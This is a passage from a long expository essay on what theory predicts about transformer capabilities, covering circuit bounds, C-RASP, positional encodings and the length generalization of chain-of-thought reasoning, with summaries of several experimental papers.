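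Sikka and Sikka briefly discuss reasoning models, which write long chains before answering, and say that "intuitively" they don't believe these overcome the limits. They fairly point out that the number of tokens a model may write is finite and can be too small for the task. They also argue that each step still has the same limited complexity, but this repeats the mistake of treating a limit on each step as a limit on the whole chain. They accept that several models working together can achieve more than one model can, and it is hard to see why several passes through the same model couldn't also achieve more than one pass.

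### What the proofs of 2026 show

This year AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades. In his November post, Aaronson mentions Anthropic's proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture related to prime numbers, and the two proofs that VP ≠ VNP. He also describes a fast new algorithm for finding the cheapest way to connect a network. Its human authors say that an OpenAI model, 6.2 Astra, generated all the main ideas, which they verified and simplified.

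None of this contradicts the TC0 bound on a single pass. A model makes a pass for each token, so writing a proof takes many passes. The VP ≠ VNP proofs also come with versions that Lean, an ordinary computer program, can check step by step. The bound doesn't apply to the whole process of writing and checking a proof.

A more basic reason is also that circuit bounds apply to problems with infinitely many instances, and a particular theorem is only one instance. Once a proof exists, a trivial circuit can print it. Deciding whether an arbitrary statement has a proof of at most n symbols is NP-complete, so if P ≠ NP, no efficient method works for every statement, but that doesn't rule out proving any particular theorem. In his 2011 essay, Aaronson asked how humans have made so much mathematical progress if finding proofs is so hard in general, and suggested that mathematicians may favour problems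 with special structure. The problems that AI systems have solved may also have such structure.

The proofs are strong evidence against sweeping claims like Sikka and Sikka's, and they support the sceptics' view that a limit on one pass is a poor guide to what a whole system can achieve. They are not evidence about whether a transformer can follow five cups without writing anything down, because the systems that found the proofs were allowed to write things down.

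## Which theory predicts what trained transformers can do

Theories based on circuit classes, counting programs and sensitivity make different predictions about whether some tasks are easy or hard for transformers. Researchers can therefore compare the theories by training transformers on those tasks.

An early comparison used the Chomsky hierarchy, which ranks languages by the kind of memory a machine needs to recognize them. Regular languages need only a fixed number of states, context-free languages need a stack, and context-sensitive languages need a tape as long as the input. In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022) trained 20,910 networks on 15 tasks from these levels, using inputs of up to 40 symbols, and tested them on inputs of up to 500. Recurrent networks fitted the hierarchy fairly well. Plain ones solved the regular tasks, and adding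 a stack or a tape let them solve many of the harder ones.

Transformers did not fit the hierarchy. They reached the passing score of 90 percent on only two tasks. One, from the bottom of the hierarchy, requires only comparing the first and last symbols. The other, from the top, is sorting with a small set of symbols, which a network can do by counting. On parity, which is also at the bottom, transformers scored 52 percent, barely better than guessing. The hierarchy is based on machines that read one symbol at a time, so it is evidently a poor guide to transformers, which read all the symbols at once.

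### Seven theories and nineteen tasks

In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, published in October, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson ran a similar comparison with seven theories designed for transformers or already applied to them. Four are AC0, TC0, C-RASP and sensitivity, which counts a task as hard if its average sensitivity grows in proportion to input length. The other three are new here.

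- Star-free languages are the regular languages that need no counting in cycles, such as odd and even. Hard-attention transformers with a mask and no positional encoding recognize exactly these.
- Massively parallel computation (MPC) treats positions as machines with small memories that exchange messages for a fixed number of rounds. Each machine can do any computation on the data it holds.
- The bounded attention prefix oracle (BAPO) measures how much information must pass from the first part of an input to the rest, wherever the cut falls. A task is easy if a fixed number of bits and a fixed number of selected tokens are always enough.

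The researchers worked out whether each of 19 tasks is easy or hard under each theory, proving new results where published ones didn't settle the question. They then ran three tests.

In the first test, the researchers trained a four-layer transformer with 256-dimensional vectors on inputs of a single size n, between 8 and 256, and tested it on new inputs of the same size. Depending on the task, n is the number of bits or symbols, pairs of brackets, or points in a network. Training sets had up to 65,536 examples. The second test measured length generalization, meaning how well models trained on sizes 8 to 32 handled sizes up to 256. The researchers ran each of 27 configurations (three model sizes with nine positional encodings) five times. In the third test, they gave five pretrained language models, with reasoning switched off, a task description and three solved examples, and used sizes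 up to 128.

A task counted as solved if at least one model reached 90 percent at the largest size, so in the second test one success among 135 trained models was enough. For most tasks, the scale was set so that guessing scored zero.

| Theory | Tasks it makes easy | Right at the training size | Right on longer inputs | Right on language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | 8 of 19 | 15 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 11 of 17 |
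| AC0 | 13 of 19 | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
| TC0 | 17 of 19 | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| C-RASP | 7 of 19 | 16 of 19 | 13 of 16 | 12 of 17 |
| MPC | 17 of 19 | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| BAPO | 13 of 19 | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
| Sensitivity | 8 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
| Everything is hard | none | 11 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 15 of 17 |

The last row is a baseline calculated from the same results. It shows how often a forecaster who predicted failure on every task would be right.

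TC0 does worse than this baseline on all three tests because fewer than half of its "easy" predictions were right: 8 of 17 at the training size, 6 of 14 on longer inputs and 2 of 15 for language models. This doesn't contradict the circuit theorem, which only gives an upper bound on what transformers can compute. But it does mean that a task's membership in TC0 is very weak evidence that a transformer will learn it.

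TC0 correctly predicted on every test that finding routes in a network would be hard, both with one-way links and with two-way links. This is weak support for the depth view, because the small transformers failed even on networks of eight points, and a theorem about networks that grow without limit can't explain a failure at that size. Every other theory that covers these two tasks also predicts that they are hard. The five-cup problem, the main example for the depth view, was not among the 19 tasks, so the best evidence for that view is still the experiments in which deeper models followed longer lists of shuffles.

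C-RASP made the best predictions of the theories that cover all the tasks. It often predicts failure, which helps because most of the tasks turned out to be hard, but it also beat the baseline by five tasks at the training size and by three on longer inputs. Its "easy" predictions were much more reliable than TC0's. Six of seven were right at the training size, and five of seven were right on longer inputs. Star-free languages did nearly as well as C-RASP at the training size but only matched the baseline on longer inputs.

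Sensitivity covers only tasks with yes-or-no inputs and predicts that just one of them, parity, is hard. That prediction held in all three tests, but a single prediction of difficulty is too little to judge the theory by.

These scores are rough. Three of the 19 tasks are versions of the same lookup problem and four concern brackets, so a theory that misjudges one kind of task can lose several points at once. The grades also depend on the amount of training. With addition, for instance, accuracy at the larger sizes was still rising as the researchers added data.

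### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A theory can predict the right result without having the right explanation, so the individual tasks are more informative than the totals.

| Task | TC0 | C-RASP | Training size | Longer inputs | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | easy | easy | solved | solved | failed |
| Parity | easy | hard | failed | failed | failed |
| One-hop lookup | easy | hard | solved | solved | failed |
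| Two-hop lookup | easy | hard | failed | failed | failed |
| Binary addition | easy | hard | failed | failed | failed |
| Finding a link in a list | easy | hard | failed | failed | solved |
| One type of bracket, any nesting | easy | easy | failed | solved | failed |
| One type of bracket, nesting capped at 4 | easy | easy | solved | failed | failed |

Majority is the clearest case against hard attention. It is hard in the models based on star-free languages, AC0 and BAPO, because none of them can add up evidence from the whole input. But small transformers learned it and generalized to inputs eight times as long as those in training.

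The theories based on AC0, C-RASP and star-free languages all correctly predicted failure on parity because parity lies outside all three classes, but the models failed for another reason. At n = 8 there are only 256 possible strings, and the largest training set had 65,536 examples, yet accuracy on the training data was between 49.7 and 59.1 percent. The models had learned very little, rather than a shortcut that broke down on new strings. Altabaa and colleagues conclude that sensitivity comes closest to the true cause, which seems right. However, each run had only 2,048 training steps, and Hahn and Rofin's models did learn parity at short fixed lengths, in one case after a long period with no progress, so longer runs might have succeeded at n = 8.

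Smaller parities were also difficult. In some tasks, the answer was the parity of two or three bits at fixed positions, and the model had to discover those positions from examples. These tasks were graded "easy" because at least one run succeeded at every size, but only one of 25 runs succeeded at each size from 64 upwards. When the input named the positions instead, the models learned to look up a single symbol at every size but never learned to combine the bits.

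The lookup tasks are k-hop induction, the main counterexample to C-RASP, with k from 1 to 3. The search starts from the last symbol and uses its most recent earlier copy. In the string

c b d a c b a

the earlier "a" is followed by "c", so the one-hop answer is "c". Two-hop lookup repeats the process from that "c". The earlier "c" is followed by "b", so the answer is "b". Small transformers learned one hop, and 5 of the 27 configurations generalized to the longest inputs. They learned two hops only at n = 8 and never learned three. C-RASP is therefore wrong about one hop, and the other expressibility theories are wrong about two and three.

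But the one-hop test rarely required looking far back. The strings used only four symbols and never had the same one twice in a row, so the earlier copy was within 16 positions about 99.8 percent of the time, even in a string of 256. The local tests in Huang and colleagues' version of C-RASP can reach that far, so a program in that version could also pass the one-hop test. The result is therefore evidence against plain C-RASP, but it is only weak evidence about lookup over long distances.

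In the link-finding task, a model must decide whether a particular link, such as one from a to b, appears in a list. A shallow circuit can compare the question with every listed link at once, but the small transformers failed when they were trained only on the final answer. The researchers then put the question first and labelled every link in the list as a match or not. The models then solved the task at every size except 128, where the best run scored 87 percent, and one configuration generalized to the longest inputs. It isn't clear how much each change contributed, but together they show that the original failure was one of learning, as with the cup-tracking models that had a target after every shuffle.

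Capped nesting is the only case in the table where every relevant theory made the wrong prediction for longer inputs. Strict scoring may be part of the reason. The models had to list exactly which symbols could legally come next at each of 2n + 1 places in a string of n bracket pairs, or 513 places for 256 pairs. If errors are independent, a model can make an error at only about one place in 4,900 and still get 90 percent of those strings completely right. But scoring can't be the whole explanation, because a model passed the same test with unlimited nesting. Huang and colleagues' models handled brackets nested 12 deep, but only on inputs up to three times as long as those in training.

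### Positional encodings can decide the outcome

The result for unlimited nesting is also odd because models trained on 256 pairs of brackets failed at that size, while a model trained on at most 32 pairs succeeded. The main difference was probably the positional encoding. Every model in the first test used rotary encoding, while the successful model in the second had no positional encoding, only a token marking the start. No other configuration worked, and this one worked in only one of five runs. C-RASP has a program for this task that needs no positions, which fits the result.

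Encodings differ in how they give a transformer the order of its tokens.

| Encoding | How it works |
|---|---|
| Absolute | adds a vector for each position, either learned or built from sine waves |
| Rotary | rotates the vectors behind the attention scores, so that position affects a score only through the distance between tokens |
| ALiBi | subtracts a penalty from each score that grows with distance |
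| T5 relative bias | adds a learned amount for each distance, with one shared value for all long distances |
| NoPE | adds nothing and relies on the mask |

Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, compared these five on ten tasks, including copying, addition and parity. They trained models with about 107 million parameters on lengths up to 20 and tested them on lengths up to 40. Nearly all the models did well at the training lengths. On longer inputs, NoPE did as well as the T5 bias or better, ALiBi ranked in the middle, and rotary and absolute encodings did poorly.

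NoPE works because position can be inferred from the causal mask. The third token can attend to three tokens and the tenth to ten. If a head weights all available tokens equally and only the first token carries a 1, the head outputs 1/3 at the third position and 1/10 at the tenth. Kazemnejad and colleagues proved that a single layer can recover every position. The attention patterns of trained NoPE models looked most like those of models with the T5 bias, which suggests that the NoPE models had learned to use distances between tokens.

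These rankings are averages over tasks, and the best encoding for one task can fail on another. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, sine-wave encodings generalized when the model had to look up a symbol at one of the first 20 positions. Relative encodings worked for one-hop lookup, and only NoPE worked for unlimited nesting. None of the nine encodings would be a good choice for a model that had to do all of these tasks.

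Some failures occur simply because longer inputs contain positions the model was not trained on. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2023) addressed this in *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers* by giving each training input a random set of increasing positions between 1 and 2,048. A string of five symbols might get positions 12, 340, 341, 1,007 and 1,960. The model learns to rely on the order of the positions, and it has already trained on high position numbers when it is given a longer string.

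This raised accuracy by an average of 12 percentage points on the 15 tasks from the Chomsky experiments, again with training on inputs up to length 40 and tests up to length 500. With relative encodings, accuracy on reversing a string rose from 58 to 95 percent. Accuracy on parity stayed near 50 percent with every encoding. That makes sense because the order of the bits doesn't affect parity, so better information about order can't help. The method also requires choosing in advance a range of positions that covers the longest input.

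Binary addition improved only to about 64 percent accuracy in these experiments. McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, got much better results by encoding each digit's place within its number. They wrote numbers backwards, so the ones digits of both numbers got the same encoding, as did the tens digits, and so on. Models trained on numbers of up to 20 digits could then add 100-digit numbers with up to 99 percent accuracy. The encoding may not account for the entire difference, because these models also wrote their answers one digit at a time, whereas Ruoss and colleagues' models produced the whole answer at once.

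Training also limits the lengths at which these encodings work. During training, the count starts at a random number from 1 to 100, so a 20-digit number can use encodings up to 119, and the model never learns any beyond that. McLeish and colleagues report generalization to about 120 digits, six times the training length. A wider range of starting points would raise the limit but not remove it.

Addition is in AC0 and is hard in C-RASP, but neither fact predicts that it becomes easy once the model can line up the digits. Even then, success can depend on the random seed. McLeish and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Yongchao Zhou and colleagues that used index hints, which are letters that label the columns. Accuracy ranged from nearly perfect at 100 digits with some seeds to zero at 90 digits with others.

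Rotary encoding, which many open language models use, has been particularly hard to describe in theory. According to *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026), formal accounts can treat it as a test of whether a position is, for example, even or odd. Jerad and colleagues found this year that in practice it behaves more like a way of looking back a fixed distance, and that it may make length generalization worse. If so, the versions of C-RASP for NoPE and absolute encodings may not describe the models that people use most.

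### Pretrained models have different strengths

Language models differ from these small transformers in size, training data and encodings. The five in Altabaa and colleagues' third test were GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all older than the strongest models of late 2026. Without reasoning, the only tasks they solved at the largest size were checking whether every bit is 1 and finding a link in a list. The small transformers never learned to find a link when trained on final answers alone, but they easily learned majority, which the language models failed.

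None of the seven theories beat the "everything is hard" baseline on the language models. Altabaa and colleagues suggest that tokenization, training data and learning many tasks at once all affect the results, and none of the theories accounts for them. The small transformers trained on thousands of examples of a single task, while the language models saw only three examples. A language model could therefore have failed because the prompt didn't bring out an ability it had.

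In *Born a Transformer*, Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) separated these possibilities by prompting pretrained models on six lookup tasks and four copying tasks, then training one of the models on the same tasks. In a typical lookup task, the model sees a string followed by a query symbol and must give the symbol just before or after the query's first or last appearance in the string. C-RASP with positional tests has programs for finding the first appearance but not the last, whether the answer is the symbol before or after it.

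When prompted with strings of 10 to 50 symbols, Llama and Qwen models did not follow this pattern. They were consistently better at finding the symbol after the query than the one before it. They did poorly on first appearances, which the theory predicts should be easy, and copied strings with repeated symbols almost perfectly, which it predicts should be hard. But 50 symbols is very short for a language model, and C-RASP's predictions concern inputs longer than those in training.

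The models made copying errors in longer texts. The researchers asked them to reproduce paragraphs of about 500 tokens of scrambled Latin filler text. Their errors almost always began after a token that was followed by different tokens in different places. If "dolor" comes before "sit" in one sentence and before "amet" in another, a model that copies by looking up the current token finds two possible continuations. The same models copied passages from recent scientific papers perfectly, perhaps because the meaning helped them choose the right continuation. Meaning often helps less with computer code and DNA sequences.

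The preference for looking forwards seems to come from pretraining. In ordinary text, finding an earlier copy of the current word and predicting what came next helps a model, while recalling what came before rarely does. The researchers found separate attention heads for the two directions. Disabling the forward heads ruined forward copying but hardly affected backward copying, and disabling the backward heads did the reverse.

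Training on the tasks themselves largely removed this preference. Veitsman and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 on inputs of up to 100 tokens and tested it on inputs of 101 to 200. The model was perfect on all six tasks that have C-RASP programs and made errors on all four that don't. This is the best evidence that C-RASP's predictions still apply after pretraining. However, it comes from one fairly small model with absolute encodings, and the researchers counted only runs that had fully learned the training data.

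One task GPT-2 failed was finding the symbol after the query's last appearance, which is essentially one-hop lookup. The small transformers passed their one-hop lookup test, but GPT-2's was harder. Every copy of the query was in the first half of the text, so GPT-2 had to look much further back, and passing required perfect accuracy rather than 90 percent. GPT-2 also used a different kind of encoding from the small models that succeeded. The two results therefore don't necessarily conflict, and the longer distances make GPT-2's failure the better test of C-RASP.

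The seven theories describe a single forward pass, and results changed greatly when GPT-5 could reason before answering. With a medium amount of reasoning, it solved most of the tasks up to n = 128, including both route-finding tasks, the only ones that TC0 rules out. It failed on brackets, probably because it had to list the legal next symbols after every prefix, up to 257 lists in all. It also failed on binary addition. Some of its responses ran out of tokens, but excluding those did not change the grade. The prompts gave each number as an unbroken string of bits, while most other tasks put spaces between the bits, so GPT-5 may have had trouble telling the digits apart.

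## Whether chain of thought still works beyond the training length

The tests of GPT-5 with reasoning only went up to size 128, and longer inputs usually need longer chains of thought. The theorems about chains show that a transformer with the right weights can write every step correctly, however many steps there are, but not that training on short chains finds those weights.

### Early tests with scratchpads

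The first detailed tests were discouraging. In *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned Google's LaMDA language models to write out the running parity of a string before answering. The training strings had up to about 20 bits and the test strings up to 40. Accuracy was nearly perfect at the training lengths and fell quickly beyond them, much as it did for models that answered directly. Among the models that answered directly, one with 64 billion parameters did about as badly on longer strings as one with 244 million.

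When a string was longer than those in training, the models made mistakes even in the first few steps, which they got right on shorter strings. They had evidently not learned a reliable way to find the bit that each step needs. If they had, and only lacked practice with longer chains, the errors should have come late in the chain. Padding the strings to a common length with dummy symbols helped, but the problem remained.

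Prompting worked better than fine-tuning. Anil and colleagues rephrased parity as a series of coin flips and put a few short worked examples in the prompt. A LaMDA model with 128 billion parameters could then follow up to 20 flips with accuracy well above chance. When they also fine-tuned the model on such prompts, its error rate per step stayed roughly constant as the chain grew. Even with a constant error rate, longer chains are less likely to be entirely correct. At 1 percent per step, about 82 percent of 20-step chains would have no errors, but only 13 percent of 200-step chains.

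The format of these prompts may have helped. Each flip had its own number and a person's name, and the worked solutions repeated both. The model could therefore find the next flip by matching labels, much as index hints let models line up the digits in addition.

### A ceiling on chains that generalize

C-RASP, the counting language, predicts length generalization fairly well for single passes, and in April Kraus and colleagues applied it to chains of thought. At each step, a C-RASP program picks the next token using counts over the input and everything written so far. They proved that any yes-or-no task such a chain can solve is in TC0, even if the program also uses periodic and local position tests. Chains of thought take transformers beyond TC0 in principle, but not if the chain must also come with C-RASP's guarantee of length generalization.

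Parity is in TC0, and it does have such a chain. The program writes E (even) and O (odd) alternately until it has written one more token than there are ones in the input. For 1101, which has three ones, it works like this:

| Chain so far | Tokens written | Ones in the input | Next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 3 | E |
| E | 1 | 3 | O |
| E O | 2 | 3 | E |
| E O E | 3 | 3 | O |
| E O E O | 4 | 3 | separator |

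After the separator, the program copies the last letter, O, as its answer and stops. The more obvious chain gives the running parity after every bit, which for 1101 is O E E O. To write the third letter of that chain, a model has to find the third bit of the input, and C-RASP cannot look up a bit by its position when the string can be any length. The alternating chain doesn't need this lookup because it only compares two counts and checks the latest letter.

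The theorem's proof uses the same limit on information that keeps C-RASP from matching two types of bracket. Once the input ends, the program can access the input only through its counts at the last few positions, and the number of possible combinations of these counts grows only polynomially with the input length. Each combination determines the whole chain and therefore the answer, so a constant-depth circuit can compute the counts and look up the answer in a stored table. The chain's length doesn't matter because the table stores only the final answer.

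This result seems to conflict with the earlier *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025), which proved that with a chain of thought, C-RASP can recognize every language that a Turing machine can, if the input is a single symbol repeated. The chains simulate a counter machine, which can raise or lower a few whole numbers and check whether they are zero. Each token records one step, so the program can find the current numbers by counting tokens. To test whether 3 is even, for example, it subtracts 2 repeatedly, goes from 1 to −1 without reaching 0, and rejects.

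The two theorems are compatible because there is only one such input of each length, so a non-uniform circuit family can store the answer for each length. The theorem of Kraus and colleagues must therefore refer to non-uniform TC0.

For some tasks, even this upper bound overstates what is possible. Jiang and colleagues proved that C-RASP chains cannot recognize palindromes, strings that read the same in both directions. A constant-depth circuit can recognize them by comparing the first symbol with the last, the second with the second-last, and so on. C-RASP fails because its counts don't distinguish enough of the possible first halves.

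### What the ceiling leaves open

Kraus and colleagues also proved a corollary about how the idealized learner described earlier can fail. Here, the learner is given every correct chain whose total length, including the input, is at most n. For any task outside TC0, there is a rule for choosing a longer test length from n such that the learner fails at infinitely many values of n. The proof covers every limit transformer, so it does not depend on whether C-RASP captures everything limit transformers can do. If the five-cup problem is outside non-uniform TC0, the corollary applies to it.

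The theorem rules out a guarantee of success, but it doesn't prove that every longer chain will fail. For example, the corollary doesn't show that the learner fails when the test length is twice n. The rule could require test lengths that grow much faster than n, and the learner could still succeed at infinitely many other values of n.

The proof also assumes a fixed alphabet and covers only transformers with no positional encoding or with learned absolute encodings. The researchers expect the result to extend to rotary and ALiBi encodings, because Yang and colleagues showed how to express these in C-RASP with positional tests. Ordinary gradient descent may do worse or better than the idealized learner. It can miss a solution that the idealized learner would find, or learn something that works at every length anyone tries.

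In *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization*, Wei (2026) uses the theorem to argue that pure transformers cannot learn to interpret sentences with unlimited nesting. Wei correctly notes that this task includes evaluating logical formulas, which is complete for NC1. But Wei goes too far in also using the theorem to explain why transformers scored 40.6 percent on tests of unfamiliar sentence structures, while systems with built-in grammatical rules scored 70.8 percent. One of the benchmarks Wei discusses nests phrases at most 12 deep. The theorem can't explain failures at such small depths, and it doesn't apply if the vocabulary can grow.

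### Labels for places and records of changes

Kraus and colleagues propose a growing vocabulary as the remedy. A model that simulates a Turing machine faces two obstacles in generalizing to longer chains. The first is copying, because the model has to return to a particular cell of the tape, which is hard when the same symbols appear in many places. The second is finding the cell's most recent value, since the machine may have written to it many times. As with the last-letter task, C-RASP can't generally pick out the last of several matches.

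Signpost tokens deal with copying by giving every tape cell a unique label, which the chain mentions whenever it uses the cell. The model can then find earlier entries for a cell by matching labels. It can also find the label it needs next, because the machine moves at most one cell at a time. These programs use C*-RASP because the labels have to come from an unlimited alphabet.

For the latest value, the chain records each change instead of each new value. Suppose that box A starts with an apple and the chain contains the records "apple to cat", "cat to hat" and "hat to apple". The current content follows from a balance for each object x:

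balance(x) = initial(x) + changes to x − changes from x

where initial(x) is 1 if the box started with x and 0 otherwise. The apple has a balance of 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, while the cat and the hat both have 1 − 1 = 0, so the box holds the apple. The order of the records doesn't affect the result, so the model never has to find the most recent one.

With these two devices, a chain can simulate any one-tape Turing machine using four tokens per step: the machine's state, the label of the current cell, a separator and the change. If the machine stops after 1,000 steps on a 100-symbol input, the simulation and the output take at most 6,202 tokens. Kraus and colleagues proved that, under any rule for choosing test lengths, an idealized learner will generalize to longer chains of this kind once its training examples are long enough.

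Real models have limited vocabularies, but their context windows are also limited, and the researchers point out that N/2 signposts are enough for a window of N tokens. The harder problem is adapting the scheme to ordinary reasoning, where it is often unclear what the cells and their values would be.

Other ways to make copying reliable also work only under certain conditions. *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs* (2024) treats a scratchpad as a series of copies, each slightly different from the one before, and pairs this with a positional encoding that suits copying. According to Kraus and colleagues, this method doesn't allow short sequences of symbols to repeat, so it can't simulate every Turing machine. They also describe a 2025 proof by Yu Huang and co-authors that gradient descent can learn to track rearrangements with a chain of thought that generalizes to longer inputs.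 That proof, too, needs a growing set of labels for the steps.

Jiang and colleagues kept the alphabet fixed and changed the positional encoding. In their design, the binary digits of a token's position determine which earlier positions it can count. The model writes filler until it reaches a position whose digits match the input. This design makes C-RASP chains as powerful as Turing machines on every kind of input. However, for an input of 20 symbols, the text has to grow beyond two million tokens before the main computation starts. Kraus and colleagues note that nobody has yet trained language models with such encodings.

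### Training on short chains, testing on longer ones

Kraus and colleagues tested their formats by training six-layer transformers with 25 million parameters from scratch. They measured length as the number of bits for parity, the number of operators and truth values for logical formulas, and the number of swaps for the task of tracking five objects. They trained the models on lengths up to 30 and tested them on lengths up to 60.

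| Task | Plain chain | Improved chain | Result beyond length 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | running parity after every bit | a new letter only when the parity changes | reliable up to 60, while the plain chain failed |
| Logical formulas | the value of each part, in order | the same, with signposts | clearly better than the plain chain |
| Five objects | all five positions after every swap | the same, with signposts | worked up to about 51 swaps |
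| Five objects | as above | signposts and records of changes | better still |

The parity result is the clearest. The difference in format can explain why only one of the two chains generalized, since only the improved chain has a C-RASP program. The task's complexity can't explain it, because both chains solve the same easy task. This fits the earlier finding by Abbe and colleagues that redesigning the scratchpad let models handle parity on strings longer than those in training.

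The other comparisons isolate the effect of the signposts less well. In the logical formulas, the signposts identified which earlier values each operator combines. Adding them requires parsing the formula, so part of the work was done before the model started. For the five objects, the list of swaps was shuffled during training only in the formats with signposts, which forced those models to rely on the labels.

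These results also come from selected runs, so typical runs may do worse. For each format, the researchers tried seven random seeds and three sets of training parameters, then kept the three runs with the best scores on a validation set that included inputs longer than those in training. They also started each training example at a random offset so that training covered position numbers and signposts from the whole test range, which required choosing the maximum length in advance. When the training length rose to 50, models trained on the five objects generalized poorly, and only one run with both devices did well. The researchers think these models needed more training.

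In a variant with only two kinds of object in the five boxes, Kraus and colleagues looked for the first mistake in each incorrect chain. Signposts greatly reduced copying mistakes, such as repeating the wrong swap. On longer inputs, most of the remaining mistakes were wrong updates to the boxes, and these stayed rare only when the chain recorded changes. This is good evidence that both theoretical obstacles also affect trained models.

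Jiang and colleagues found an even sharper contrast when they trained transformers on five arithmetic tasks, including recognizing primes and checking multiplication, with inputs of up to 100 symbols.

| Input format | Up to 100 symbols | 101 to 200 | 201 to 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A repeated symbol, no positional encoding | at least 99.9% | at least 99.9% | at least 99.7% |
| Binary, with the special encoding | 100% | 100% | 100% |
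| Binary, without it | 64.4% to 95.0% | at most 0.4% | 0% |

Without the special encoding, the model for primes was right 95 percent of the time at the training lengths and almost never right on inputs just over 100 symbols long. Positional encodings also mattered in *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025), which trained models to write out the steps of parity on inputs of 10 to 40 bits and tested them on up to 200. Models generalized much worse when a different encoding replaced one that gives related tokens matching position numbers.

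### Pretrained models

Kraus and colleagues also tried signposts in prompts for three pretrained language models, using ordinary numbers as the labels: Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters), Mistral Small (24 billion) and Llama 3.3 (70 billion). Each prompt contained five worked examples, and they tested 100 problems at each of five lengths from 10 to 30. Signposts generally improved accuracy on both logical formulas and the five objects, and the improvement was larger on longer problems. Without signposts, models sometimes did worse than random guessing because they stopped following the required format.

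All three models were asked to read short programs and report the final values of some variables without writing any steps. They did better on versions of the programs that had comments such as "9 -> 0" wherever a variable changed. But in the sample prompt, no variable changes more than once, so every comment gives a final value. A model could do well on such a program by finding the right comment, without counting changes.

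These experiments support the advice to label the steps. They are weaker evidence about length generalization, because nobody controlled the lengths of similar problems in the models' original training data.

Longer chains can also make a pretrained model less accurate than no chain. In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) fine-tuned Qwen, Gemma and Llama models to decide whether statements in propositional logic are true. Some models learned to write a proof first, while others answered directly. They trained the models on statements with proofs up to the median length and tested them on statements with longer proofs.

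Writing a proof generally helped on varied statements with fairly short proofs. It generally hurt on versions of the pigeonhole principle, which says that if there are more pigeons than holes, some hole must hold at least two pigeons. These versions all look alike, but their proofs can be exponentially long. On them, a 7-billion-parameter model that wrote proofs scored up to 50 percentage points below one that answered directly.

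The models that answered directly did not necessarily reason better. The models that wrote proofs made fewer false judgements overall, but they often failed to finish on the long problems. An unfinished proof gives no answer, while a model that answers directly always has some chance of guessing correctly. Tong and colleagues also checked the proofs in Lean and found that some correct answers followed invalid proofs, so final-answer accuracy can overstate how well the chain of thought works.

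### Learning each step from examples

A model has to learn a chain of thought before it can generalize it. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) studies a version of parity in which only some of the bits count and the model has to discover which. The chain combines the relevant bits in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on.

If training uses only the final answer, gradient descent gets almost no guidance, just as when it has to tell one ring from three. With the intermediate results, however, each step gives a clear signal. Write each bit as 1 or −1, so that the parity of several bits is their product, and let z be the correct result of combining bits x and y. Then

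x · y · z = 1

in every training example, while the same product for a wrong pair averages about zero. The gradient therefore points to the right pair. Kim and Suzuki proved that a one-layer transformer can learn all the steps in a single update this way, given somewhat more than d² examples for inputs of d bits.

This proof uses teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct earlier steps during training instead of its own. Without it, early mistakes spoil the later steps. Kim and Suzuki showed that a model can still learn the parity of k bits in log₂ k updates if it checks its intermediate steps and blocks those that depend on uninformative results. In experiments with 64-bit inputs and 32 relevant bits, both teacher forcing and self-checking worked. Models trained only on final answers or on their own unchecked chains never gave final answers better than guessing.

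None of this shows that the model can handle 65 bits. Its attention weights depend only on position, with a separate weight for each pair of positions, so it has no weights for a new position. The proof explains why written steps make parity learnable at a fixed length. Generalizing to longer inputs requires a step that works the same way at every position. *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) describes a reusable step. A one-layer transformer trained on even pairs, a simpler two-symbol task, can solve parity without further training by using chain of thought to repeatedly apply what it learned.

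### Learning steps from final answers

Developers often train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers and leaves the model to find its own steps. Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, asked when this produces a step-by-step procedure that also works on longer problems. Their model receives the links of two separate one-way paths, each with n points, and a starting point on one of them. It has to name the last point on that path, and it can write other points before answering.

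The best procedure is to follow the links one at a time, but an untrained model sometimes jumps elsewhere. After a long jump, it is equally likely to finish on either path. Its chance of a correct answer from a starting point v is therefore

S(v) = (1 − h(v)) · S₀(v) + ½ · h(v)

where h(v) is the chance of a long jump along the way and S₀(v) is the chance of success without one. Suppose that each step has a 10 percent chance of a long jump. Over three steps, the model avoids jumping 73 percent of the time, so the reward depends strongly on whether it follows the links. Over 50 steps, it avoids jumping only 0.5 percent of the time. The answer is then almost a coin toss, and the reward says very little about which steps were good.

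Ran-Milo and colleagues proved that a simplified one-layer transformer that begins training with a slight preference for moving forward learns to follow the links in time polynomial in n, provided enough training examples start within a fixed distance of the end. It can then follow them from points further away than any in training. They also proved that if every example starts at least some fixed fraction of n from the end, the model's behaviour hardly changes even after exponentially long training.

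This does not contradict the TC0 limit. The task avoids both obstacles that Kraus and colleagues identified. Every point has its own symbol, so the vocabulary grows with the problem, and each point has only one outgoing link, so there is no older value to confuse with the latest one. For a given n, the input is also the same size wherever the starting point is, so the theorem covers taking more steps but not handling longer inputs.

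The researchers tested the idea by training Qwen2.5-3B on systems of arithmetic equations, with rewards for the final answer and the required format. They measured difficulty by how much reasoning a problem needs and tested the model at difficulty 15.

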